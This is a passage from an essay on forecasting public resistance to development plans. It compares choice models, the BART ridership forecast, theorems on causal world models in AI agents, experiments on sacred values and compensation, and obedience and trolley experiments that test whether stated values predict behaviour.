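where the sum covers all the actions available. The situation *s*\* can now be unprecedented, but the weights have to stay the same, and so does the way people turn scores into choices. The forecaster must also know what people will believe about *s*\*, and the list of features must include everything about it that matters to them.

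Economists' models have often failed to meet these demanding conditions. Heckman concedes that early models of this type sometimes produced absurd estimates, and that many economists took a 1986 paper by Robert LaLonde to show that such methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. But he reports that the models consistent with data from before the programme came close to the experimental results. This suggests that a planner should discard any value model that can't reproduce how people behaved before the plan.

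### A railway nobody had ridden

The best-known success of this approach is a forecast of ridership on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway around San Francisco. McFadden (2002) describes in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* how his team made the forecast before BART opened.

Planners at the time relied on gravity models. They divided a city into zones and assumed that travel between two zones increases with their size and falls with travel time between them. These models worked for tracking existing flows but were little use for predicting the effects of a new railway. McFadden instead modelled how individual commuters chose between ways of getting to work, using features such as the waiting time and the number of blocks to the bus stop.

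An example with invented numbers shows how a logit model handles a railway that nobody has used. Suppose people's choices between car and bus imply that each minute of travel lowers an option's score by 0.05 and each dollar lowers it by 0.5. A car trip of 30 minutes costing $3 scores −3, and a bus trip of 60 minutes costing $1 scores −3.5. The logit formula predicts that 62% of commuters will drive and 38% will take the bus. A new train that takes 40 minutes and costs $2 would also score −3, so the formula predicts about 38% each for the train and the car, and 23% for the bus.

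How people weigh time and cost when choosing between cars and buses can help predict whether they will use a new train, because every way of travelling has a time and a cost. The effect of comfort is harder to predict. If people prefer cars to buses even when time and cost are equal, a forecaster can measure that preference, but still has to guess whether riding the train will feel more like driving or taking the bus.

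McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972, surveyed a larger group in 1973, and interviewed the larger group again in 1975, when BART was running. These were the shares of journeys to work:

| Way of travelling | Actual | Predicted | Predicted minus actual, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% | −4.1 |

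The official forecast for BART was about 15%. McFadden says it rested very loosely on gravity models, along with some "BART boosterism", so it was not a fair test of forecasting from behaviour. Official forecasts for American railways were often too high. In a 1989 study of ten federally funded projects, forecasts exceeded actual ridership by 65% on average (reported in Transfers Magazine, 2019).

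McFadden also admits that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". The team overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus. The logit formula may have contributed to the bus error, because it assumes that a new train takes passengers from cars and buses in proportion to their existing shares. If the train mostly attracts bus riders, the formula will overpredict bus use. Overall, the model put about 4% of journeys in the wrong category, so its error of 0.1 percentage points for BART involved some luck, though the forecast was still impressive for a railway that had not yet carried any passengers.

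### Why a cemetery is harder than a commute

Commuters trade time against money every working day, and they face different fares and distances, so a survey can show how they weigh the two. Families rarely have to choose between a grave and something else, so few past choices show how much a grave matters to them. Commuters' choices also have little effect on one another, and few people feel insulted by a new train or wonder what the transport authority will demand next.

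The formula may also be wrong for moral commitments. If money has any positive weight, the predicted chance that a family accepts compensation approaches 100% as the offer rises. The model therefore assumes, before anyone has collected data, that every family would almost certainly accept a large enough offer. If some families hold the grave sacred and would refuse any amount, the model is misspecified, and surveying more families would make its estimates more precise without correcting the error.

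McFadden notes that people's perceptions are volatile when they choose between unfamiliar options. He thinks asking people more about what they would do in carefully described hypothetical situations has made forecasts for new products much better. Planners could ask villagers such questions too, though villagers have more reason than commuters to answer strategically.

### When the plan changes what people value

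A model of people's values can also fail in a new situation, because those values may change. Lucas expected tastes to be reasonably stable, including people's willingness to work more now and less later, but he didn't show that they were. A contributor to the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* gave consumers' preferences as an example of relationships that keep changing.

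A plan can itself change people's values. Someone in El Limón who seldom visited the cemetery might start to regard it as sacred because the government closed it, or because the neighbours held a vigil there. A planner who had carefully measured that person's values a year earlier would underestimate the opposition. The planner could try to model how threats create moral commitments, but that relationship might change too.

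Some patterns of behaviour could be more stable than values. If few farmers can leave their fields during the harvest, marches will probably be smaller then, whether people come to care more or less about the graves. Heckman explains that economists originally called a relation structural if it stayed the same under a particular class of policies. So planners have to work out which relations their own plan would change, and they might forecast better from a model of values for one plan and from past behaviour for another.

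### What a robust predictor must have learned

A planner could train an AI system on so many situations that it copes with new ones, but the system would still have to learn a causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and how strongly, so that it predicts what happens if someone changes one of them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that a system that makes good decisions across a wide enough range of changes must have learned such a model.

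The proof recovers this model from the system's decisions. Suppose a planner must decide whether to set money aside for a delay. Setting it aside costs 1, and not having it when people protest costs 4, so a good planner sets it aside whenever the chance of protest exceeds 25%. Now suppose the planner is told that with probability *k* there will be no public hearing, and that otherwise a storm will make protest impossible. If the planner starts setting money aside once *k* passes about 42%, they are acting as if the chance of protest without a hearing were 60%, because 0.42 × 0.6 is about 0.25. If the planner's decisions are nearly optimal, this figure must also be nearly right. Asking enough questions of this kind recovers the whole causal model. When the decisions are only slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

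The theorem assumes that the system decides well under changes to every relevant part of the environment, that it knows what has changed, and that its goal is known. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the environment, which is true of setting money aside but not of flooding a cemetery, where the decision causes the protest. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this last assumption, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

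Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for systems that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can see how the system acts for each goal can recover an estimate of *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

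where *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle and *δ* is its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible system. With *n* = 51 and *δ* = 0, the error for an event with a probability of 50% is at most 10 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the limit is about 2 points, which is twice the probability itself. As Richens and colleagues point out, a capable system need not have learned about rare events. That is bad news for anyone who wants to predict a revolt. They also proved that a system that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model at all.

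This proof assumes that the system observes the whole environment and that every state can be reached from every other. The first assumption fails here because nobody can observe villagers' intentions, and the second is doubtful because a flooded cemetery is hard to restore. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that a system observes only in part.

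Neither theorem implies that a model of people has to refer to values. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful. "Closing a cemetery causes protest, and a hearing reduces it" is a causal model that doesn't mention what anyone cares about. It might be enough for a planner who only varies the hearings. But if regard for the dead affects who protests, and varies between villages or over time, a planner who has to be right in all those cases must represent something that plays the same role, even if the planner doesn't call it a value.

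Knowing what people value may not be enough to predict their next choice. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. An observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and has seen the results of both treatments, but has never seen it treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two causal models fit the observer's evidence equally well. Under one, the new patients would score 0.8 on average with the second treatment and 0.2 with the first. Under the other, they would score 0.4 with the second and 0.8 with the first. The observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose without knowing which model it has learned. In other cases the observer can rule out some choices, and this is generally easier if the new circumstance was common in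 the past.

The same problem could arise with a family that has petitioned against every closure. The family may think that petitions delay the work, or that they attract newspapers. If the newspapers lose interest, a family that believes in delay will petition again, but one that was counting on publicity may try something else.

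## Do moral commitments change how people respond to incentives?

A logit model mispredicts resistance if some families would refuse any payment for a grave. The error is worse if an offer of money makes them more hostile, because the model then predicts the least resistance where an authority has provoked the most. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) tested whether such offers have this effect on people with moral commitments.

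### Peace deals with and without money

Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed the proposed compromises. The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they ruled out a compromise however great the benefit to their own people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, who were asked about giving up part of the Land of Israel, and 54% of the students, who were asked about Jerusalem and the right of Palestinian refugees to return. About 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

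Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. One version contained only the compromise, another added a material benefit, and another added a symbolic concession from the other side. The researchers ran two experiments in each group. These are the terms of one from each:

| Group | Compromise | Added benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
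| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

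The added benefit reduced anger at the deal and support for violent opposition to it among settlers and students who were not absolutists, but increased both among absolutist settlers, students and refugees. One settler deal offered no money, only a promise that Israelis would live in peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism. Absolutist settlers still reacted worse to this deal than to the same deal without the promise.

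Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust by about half, and the odds that a settler would express intense support for a violent response by three quarters. Participants did not seem to think these concessions made the deal more likely to succeed. A model of people's values that includes only material benefits would therefore give no reason to expect the change.

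Leaders gave similar answers in interviews, except that they didn't consider an apology enough. Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007), in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, report that Musa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, refused to give up the right of return, and refused more emphatically when the deal included substantial American aid. He said an apology was important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land and something had to be done about it. So a forecaster can't assume that people with sacred values are indifferent to material terms.

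The experiments recorded what people said about hypothetical deals and violence, and people don't always act on what they tell a surveyor. The researchers assigned the deals at random but could not assign absolutism, so something else about absolutists may explain why they reacted differently. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. This matters little for the main result, since a two-tailed test would double the *p*-values for support for violence to about 0.013 at most. It matters more for the finding that a symbolic concession reduced settlers' average support for violence, where *p* was about 0.06 even with a one-tailed test. The graphs plot reactions relative to the average, so they show which way people moved but not how many would resist.

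### Attempts to repeat the result

Several of the same researchers later studied Iran's nuclear programme. In *Emerging sacred values*, Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues (2009) found that some Iranians treated the programme as sacred and disapproved more of a deal to end it if the deal included money. The sum was $40 billion, according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. The sample was only 72 people, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010).

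In a later, larger study, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues asked 1,418 Iranians online about nuclear energy. Fourteen percent said that Iran should not stop its programme no matter how great the benefits. The researchers offered some participants a deal that included $40 billion, and told others that Iran would face more sanctions if it refused. Among the 14%, these additions raised how much anger they expected from the Iranian public (*p* = 0.013) and lowered approval, though the result for approval is weak (*p* = 0.041, one-tailed). The researchers also asked participants whether the deal was meant to mislead Iranians. Adjusting for the answers did not change the results, so suspicion probably doesn't explain them. The other 86% reacted about the same to every version of the deal, so the money did not raise their approval either.

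The researchers asked another 579 Iranians the same questions about nuclear *weapons*. Thirteen percent held the weapons programme sacred, but neither money nor sanctions made them more hostile to the deal. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the backfire was specific to energy, which participants connected more closely with religious duty and national respect. This is plausible, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 for anger and 0.55 for approval), and with only 75 people who held the weapons programme sacred, the second experiment may have been too small to detect a backfire. A forecaster who knows only that someone would refuse "no matter how great the benefits" still can't be sure how that person will react to an offer.

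No independent team appears to have repeated the original experiment, but some have found related effects. Using survey experiments, Manekin, Grossman and Mitts (2018) found in *Contested Ground* that a substantial part of Israel's Jewish population, including many voters for centrist parties, is attached to the West Bank for intangible reasons. They did not test whether offers of money make these people angrier.

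The best recent evidence comes from Ukraine, and it concerns losses and risks rather than payments. In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026), 2,580 Ukrainians chose between pairs of strategies for the war that differed in how many people would die, how likely a Russian nuclear strike was, how much territory Ukraine would lose and who would govern it. When respondents could reject a Russian-controlled government, 76% to 77% did so whatever the other losses and risks, compared with 79% in July 2022. Half of the respondents saw much higher figures, with up to 160,000 military deaths and a 45% risk of a nuclear strike, and they answered much as the others did. Opposition to giving up territory weakened more. When neither strategy led to a Russian-controlled government, 65% chose to keep all of Ukraine's territory regardless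 of the deaths and nuclear risk, down from 72%.

The evidence that some people ignore incentives is stronger than the evidence that incentives backfire. This distinction matters less to a forecaster than one might expect.

### Paying a village to take nuclear waste

Offers of money can also turn people against a plan they had been willing to accept. In 1997 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published surveys of Swiss residents who might have had to live near a nuclear waste site. In one survey, of 305 residents, 50.8% were willing to accept the site, but only 24.6% were when offered compensation. In another, of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), the size of the payment made no difference.

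The usual explanation is that payment crowds out civic duty: people who would have accepted the site for the good of the country stop seeing it that way once they are offered money. The offer might also make people think the site is more dangerous than they had believed. Either way, this differs from the case of the settlers, whose moral commitment was a reason to oppose the plan and whose opposition was strengthened by money. The Swiss residents' sense of duty was a reason to accept the plan, and money seems to have weakened it.

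The village of Wolfenschiessen then voted on a real offer. Under a 1994 agreement, it would receive 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for forty years, according to Année politique suisse. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg* reports that 63% of voters agreed to host the company that would build and run the site, so a forecast based on the 24.6% would have been badly wrong.

Payment may still have had a crowding-out effect, since nobody knows how the village would have voted without the money. The money also went to the village as a whole, whereas the surveys had described payments of up to $8,700 per person. But the later votes look more like ordinary self-interest. The surrounding canton, Nidwalden, also had to approve the project, and 52.5% of its voters rejected it in 1995. In 2002, 57.5% voted against a smaller project, for a test gallery only. The village, which would have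 gained financially, was again in favour, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

### Does everyone have a price?

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports experiments in which, when someone put a price on what people held sacred, they responded with outrage and "moral cleansing", meaning that they tried to reaffirm the values under threat. But the psychologist Philip Tetlock thinks that many sacred values are pseudo-sacred, in that people call them absolute but trade them off when they have to. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reviews research which found that people often go along with such a trade-off if someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. For example, *Omission and Compromise* (Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which seemingly absolute opposition to selling organs fell substantially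 when the researchers emphasised that the sales would save many lives.

Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, point out that most research on sacred values involved low stakes. They argue that people must defer less to these values as the stakes rise, because nobody can give unlimited resources to every sacred cause. If they are right, a planner will overestimate people's absolutism by measuring it with a survey question whose answer has no consequences for the respondent.

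Experiments on fairness give some support to this view. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the split, neither gets anything. Responders often reject unfair offers, giving up money to punish the proposer. For years, economists found that responders did this about as often when the sums were larger.

*Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) used much larger sums and a design that got proposers to make many low offers. Responders rejected over a quarter of the offers when the sum at stake was about a month's income but, according to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), one out of 24 when it was about a year's income. Earlier evidence was mixed. In Indonesia, Cameron's *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (1995) raised the stakes to three times the average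 participant's monthly spending and reported no fall in rejections. The version Cameron later published reports that responders did become more willing to accept, and that people rejected more offers when the money was hypothetical. Studies that use hypothetical peace deals may therefore overstate how often people would reject real ones.

These results show that ordinary resentment of a bad offer fades when enough money is at stake, but it's unclear how far they apply to sacred values. Like a responder who rejects a low offer, a villager who turns down compensation gives up money on principle. But accepting 10% of a stranger's windfall doesn't require anyone to give up a grave or a homeland, and the researchers didn't ask whether any responders held fairness sacred.

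In *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), Atran and Axelrod answer the claim that sacred values are only pseudo-sacred with the case of the Lakota Sioux. The Sioux are impoverished, yet they have refused hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills, which the US government has claimed since 1877. Atran and Axelrod argue that it predicts nothing to say the Sioux value something else, such as their identity as a people, more than money, because the same can be said of any refusal after the fact. This is a good answer to the claim that everyone has a price in principle, but a weaker one to Tetlock's prediction that refusals become rarer as stakes rise. That prediction could be tested, and it might be true of most people who call a value absolute. In Ukraine, raising the hypothetical toll of the war made little difference to people's willingness to give up territory, but after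 two and a half years of real war some had become readier to do so.

The amount of money and its purpose also matter. Atran and Axelrod describe interviews with families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers about how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. Interviewees found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. They thought it reasonable for a family to receive a little help after losing a wage earner and often a house, but that a large payment would make it look as if the bomber had acted for money.

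### Forecasting opposition in a mixed village

If Tetlock is right about some people and Ginges and colleagues are right about others, a forecaster needs to know how many people are in each group. An invented example shows how much those numbers matter.

Suppose an authority wants to take people's land for a reservoir and offers each owner compensation. Among ordinary owners, 60% oppose the plan if they are offered nothing, and opposition falls by 4 percentage points for every $10,000. Among absolutists, 70% oppose it if they are offered nothing, and opposition *rises* by 2 points for every $10,000. If *a* is the share of absolutists and *x* is the offer in units of $10,000, total opposition in percent is

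(1 − *a*)(60 − 4*x*) + *a*(70 + 2*x*) = 60 + 10*a* + (6*a* − 4)*x*

The offer raises total opposition only if 6*a* is greater than 4, so only if absolutists are more than two thirds of the owners.

| Share of absolutists | Opposition with no offer | At $50,000 | At $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| One tenth | 61% | 44% | 27% |
| Half | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Two thirds | 67% | 67% | 67% |
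| Four fifths | 68% | 72% | 76% |

If all of the authority's past cases involved ordinary owners, a behaviour-only model fitted to them would forecast 20% opposition at $100,000. Actual opposition would be 55% if half of the owners in the new village were absolutists, and 76% if four fifths were. Asking people, before making an offer, whether they oppose the plan would not help much, because opposition at that stage varies only between 60% and 68%.

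Most of this error would remain even if money never backfired. If 70% of absolutists opposed the plan whatever the price, opposition at $100,000 would be 45% in the village where they are half of the owners. The behaviour-only forecast would still be 25 points too low, compared with 35 points if money backfires. So a forecast based on ordinary owners could be far off even if the backfire effect in Ginges and colleagues' experiments isn't real.

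A value model that includes absolutists can still be wrong if it misjudges their share of the owners. At $100,000, 90% of absolutists and 20% of ordinary owners oppose the plan, so every error of 10 percentage points in that share shifts the forecast by 7 points. If the forecaster assumes that one tenth of the owners are absolutists, the forecast is 27%. Actual opposition is 55%, so this is barely better than the 20% forecast by a model without absolutists.

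The value model can even be less accurate than the behaviour-only model, which in effect assumes that there are no absolutists. In this example, the value model is more accurate only if its estimate of their share is less than twice the true share. Suppose one tenth of the owners are absolutists, but a forecaster guesses 30% after listening to speeches at a rally. The value model then predicts 41% and the behaviour-only model 20%, while the true figure is 27%. Knowing that sacred values exist therefore doesn't help a forecaster much without a good estimate of how common they are. Survey estimates range from 13% for Iranian nuclear weapons to about 80% for the refugees' right of return, so there is no typical figure to use instead.

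The straight lines in the example are also an assumption. They can't continue beyond $150,000, where opposition reaches zero among ordinary owners and 100% among absolutists. If the Swiss surveys are a better guide, opposition would jump as soon as the authority mentioned money and then stay about the same, however much it offered.

### What if the records included sacred objects?

The behaviour-only model in the example fails because of what is missing from its data. Suppose the authority's files also contained past cases in which it took temples, burial grounds and ancestral land, and that someone had marked these cases with *s* = 1 and all the others with *s* = 0. A statistician could then fit

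opposition = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *b*₂*s* + *b*₃*sx*

The last term lets money have a different effect when the object is sacred. If half of the owners in those cases were absolutists, the model would estimate that opposition starts at 65% and falls by only 1 point for every $10,000. It would correctly forecast 55% for a new village with the same mix, without representing anyone's values. If absolutists were a large majority in enough of the cases, it could even estimate that money increases opposition.

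But the forecast is accurate only if the mix of owners stays the same. If four fifths of the owners in the new village are absolutists, the model will still forecast 55%, but the actual figure will be 76%. The statistician could improve the model by adding other observable features that go with sacred values. In Iran, for example, Dehghani and colleagues found that 26% of participants who preferred the flag of the Islamic Republic held the nuclear programme sacred, compared with 9% of those who preferred a plain flag. In the invented village, a difference of that size in the share of absolutists would change the forecast at $100,000 by about 12 points. Where participants lived made less difference, with 18% holding the programme sacred in more rural provinces and 13% in urban areas.

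Someone also has to decide which cases to mark as sacred. That is fairly easy for a temple, but Iran's nuclear energy programme became sacred to some people only recently, and records of older disputes would have given no reason to mark it. People also differ in whether they will accept payment for burial grounds and ancestral land. The Sioux refused a fortune for the Black Hills, while the Phnong families in Cambodia named a price in buffaloes for their flooded graves. A model that puts both cases in the same category will learn an average response to money that may fit neither, and apply it to El Limón.

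## How often do people act on the values they profess?

Forecasters usually estimate the share of absolutists in a village from what the villagers say about themselves. This works only if people who say they would refuse actually refuse. The best evidence against forecasting from values comes from psychologists who tested this assumption by asking some people what they would do in a morally difficult situation and then watching what others did in it.

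### Orders to give electric shocks

The most famous of these experiments took place at Yale in the early 1960s. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), each volunteer read word pairs to a man strapped to a chair in the next room and was told to shock him for every mistake. The shocks rose in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an accomplice and felt nothing, but he pounded on the wall at 300 volts and fell silent after 315. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to continue, with prompts as strong as "You have no other choice, you must go on."

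Milgram gave 14 psychology students a detailed description of this set-up and asked how many of 100 Americans would continue to 450 volts. Their answers ranged from none to three, with an average of 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 volunteers (65%) did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts.

In another version, the accomplice complained aloud and, at 150 volts, demanded to be let out. Psychiatrists expected most people to stop by then and about one in a thousand to give the strongest shock. *The Perils of Obedience* reports that 25 of 40 participants gave that shock. The students' forecast was too low by a factor of about 50, and the psychiatrists' by about 600.

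Obedience varied between versions of Milgram's experiment, so the 65% figure is not a general rate. He ran 24 versions, and obedience peaked at 37 out of 40 in one that involved a group, according to the Dublin Review of Books. The lowest rate was zero, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. According to the same textbook, researchers who studied Milgram's archives, including Nicholson and Perry, found that the volunteers were more distressed and less thoroughly debriefed than he had suggested. Greater distress makes it more likely that the people who obeyed were acting against their values, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, because they were about what people would do.

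### Reporting an unethical researcher

In a later experiment at VU University in Amsterdam, resisting was much easier. A stern experimenter told 149 students, one at a time, about a study in Rome that had cut six people off from sight and sound. They had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had ignored two who asked to stop. The experimenter said he wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked each participant to write to fellow students recommending it, using words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leaving out the harmful effects. He then left the participant alone for seven minutes in a room with a mailbox and forms for reporting him to a research committee.

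The researchers gave another 138 students a detailed description of the situation and asked them what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student | What participants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 18.8% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 43.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the experimenter | 64.5% | 37.3% | 9.4% |

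The students were more realistic about others than about themselves, but they still greatly overestimated resistance. Milgram's results would have been a better guide. The researchers expected obedience to exceed the 65% he found, because their request involved a milder kind of harm, and it did.

Nine of the 14 people who reported the experimenter had also written the recommendation he asked for. Including them, 83% of participants wrote it. Counting only the recommendations would have missed these nine people's reports, just as counting only the moved graves in Zhoukou would have missed the rebuilt tombs.

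### Five mice or one

These experiments compared forecasts with what other people did, so they don't show whether people's stated values predict their own choices. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this on 192 students. The students first judged ten imaginary dilemmas about harming one person to save several. A week or two later, each stood in front of two cages connected to a shock machine. After 20 seconds, five mice would get a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to one other mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but most students found the choice very uncomfortable.

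Students who had been more willing to sacrifice one person in the imaginary dilemmas were not significantly more likely to press the button. The odds ratio was 1.35 (*p* = 0.41), where 1 means no relationship. Among 83 other students who only imagined the mice, the odds ratio was 2.14 (*p* = 0.03). Of these students, 34% said they would let the five mice suffer, but only 16% of those in the laboratory did so.

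Students' answers to the dilemmas did predict how much they doubted their real choice and how uncomfortable it made them. This is little help in forecasting resistance, because people can feel bad about a plan without acting against it.

Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that the experiment's odds ratios of 1.35 and 2.14 did not differ significantly. Bostyn and Roets (2019) agreed in their reply and added that the experiment had too few participants to test the difference properly. Plunkett and Greene (2019) found a marginally significant link between the students' ratings and the real choice when they combined the ratings differently. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, reported an opposite result in experiments where the harm was lost meals instead of electric shocks.

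Another problem is that each student made only one real choice. *Beyond Trolleyology* notes that many studies of this kind rely on single observations, which contain a lot of random error. The usual formula for the effect of such error is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of predictor × reliability of outcome)

The ten dilemmas had a combined reliability of 0.86. If a single choice about mice has a reliability of 0.3, which is only a guess, a true correlation of 0.3 between the two would appear as 0.15, about the weakest the experiment had a good chance of detecting. So people's values could influence such choices more than the results suggest. A planner can't remove the randomness from one person's decision, but much of it would average out over a village.

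Bostyn and colleagues later ran a larger experiment with human victims, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025). The 794 participants could either let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third person. This time, answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately" predicted real choices, though Bostyn calls the connection very modest in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

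Each participant then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched. According to Bostyn, people's first decisions did not help predict their second. This is possible even though two thirds repeated their choice. If 80% of people choose the more popular option in each round, and each person's two choices are unrelated, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% will switch.

So past behaviour was no guide here either, even though the situation was almost identical. The main reason people gave for switching was to spread the pain fairly. "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before," one participant said. A model that included fairness over time could have predicted some of this switching, but the imaginary dilemmas included no questions about it. The same could happen on a river where one village has already given up its land for an earlier dam.

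### Habits and first times

Past behaviour predicts some actions better than others. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, combined earlier studies and found that it predicts later behaviour in two ways. When people do something often and in a stable setting, it becomes automatic, and how often they did it before directly predicts whether they will do it again. When an action is unfamiliar, or the setting is unstable or difficult, people usually have to decide consciously, guided by their intentions. Past behaviour then matters mainly because it helps shape those intentions.

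The psychologist Harry Triandis put the point more strongly in 1977, in a passage that Ji and Wood (2007) quote in *Habitual purchase and consumption*. He thought that intention alone determines behaviour that is "new, untried, and unlearned". Resisting or accepting the removal of a grave would be such behaviour for a family that has never faced it. If Triandis was right, a forecaster should ask what the family intends, because its record of paying taxes and obeying traffic laws is little help in predicting what it will do.

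This seems to conflict with the experiments on obedience. Nobody in Milgram's laboratory had given a stranger 450 volts before, yet people were very bad at predicting what they and others would do. One explanation is that the act was new but following instructions was not. Milgram called obedience a deeply ingrained tendency, and people practise it often in schools and offices. Another is that the forecasts in these experiments were not really intentions. The students in Amsterdam were imagining a situation they never expected to face, whereas a family that has received a removal notice has had to think about what to do.

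An intention also differs from a value. Someone who intends to join a march has already considered practical matters such as the bus fare, the harvest and the police. So if intentions predict rare actions well, forecasters have reason to ask people about their plans, but this does not show that they could have inferred those plans from people's values.

### Who joins a protest

Research on collective action is more directly about resistance. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 182 results on why people take part in protests and similar action. It found that a sense of injustice, a belief that the group can succeed and identification with the group each had a medium-sized effect. *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) added moral conviction and drew on 1,235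 results from 403 samples. According to *Cultural Logics of Honor, Face, and Dignity*, all four motives mattered across groups and cultures, although their influence varied between cultures.

By convention, a correlation of about 0.3 is a medium-sized effect. Suppose that half of the people in a district think a dam is morally wrong, and that 10% of the district protests. If the correlation between moral conviction and protest were 0.3, about 19% of those who think the dam is wrong would protest, and about 1% of the others. Moral conviction would then be very useful for predicting *who* protests, but a planner who expected everyone with that conviction to protest would overestimate the crowd by a factor of five.

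These correlations may also be higher than they would be for real protests, because researchers often measure whether people *intend* to take part. People who report strong feelings in a survey can easily add that they would march. Both *Cultural Logics of Honor, Face, and Dignity* and *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) studied intentions. The second paper points out that nearly all research on these motives took place in democracies, where protest is relatively safe, so it added fear and a sense of moral obligation as predictors.

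People sometimes underestimate how much values matter. Chicago Booth Review's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes surveys by Dungan, Young and Waytz about misconduct at work. Concern for others and loyalty were linked to whether employees reported what they had seen. People asked to predict what would matter named features of the organisation instead. But the employees were describing their own past decisions, and those who reported a colleague may remember their motives as more moral than they were.

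### Were the forecasts based on a bad model?

Supporters of value models can reply that the psychiatrists and students used a poor model. A good one would include fear, deference to authority, the consequences of refusing and doubt about who is right. On this view, the forecasters knew that people dislike hurting strangers but overlooked what else people care about.

Milgram's experiments give this reply some support. In one version, the volunteers could choose the level of each shock. The average was below 60 volts, and 38 of 40 people never went above 150. This is close to what the psychiatrists had predicted for people under orders. The psychiatrists seem to have been roughly right about how willing people are to hurt someone, but badly wrong about the effect of an experimenter's orders.

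Some volunteers also explained their obedience in terms of values. Morris Braverman, a social worker who went on giving shocks while struggling to hide his laughter, later wrote that he had valued a memory experiment above not hurting a helpless person. A forecaster who knew how much people respect science might have expected more obedience, though probably not as much as 65%.

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) came closer to testing the reply. Each participant received £20 and could spend it over 20 rounds to reduce the electric shocks another person received. Participants kept whatever was left, multiplied by up to ten. Of 88 people surveyed beforehand, 74% thought participants would keep less money if the shocks and the money were real than if they were imaginary. In fact, people who faced the real choice kept £12.52 on average, while people who read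 a short description said they would keep £1.53.

The researchers then made the imaginary version more realistic in three steps. They gave some participants a fuller description, had others go through all 20 rounds on a computer, and had a third group also meet the other person and feel a sample shock. People kept more with each step. In the most realistic version they kept about as much as in the real experiment, although the money and the shocks were still imaginary. The original error therefore came largely from not knowing what the situation would be like.

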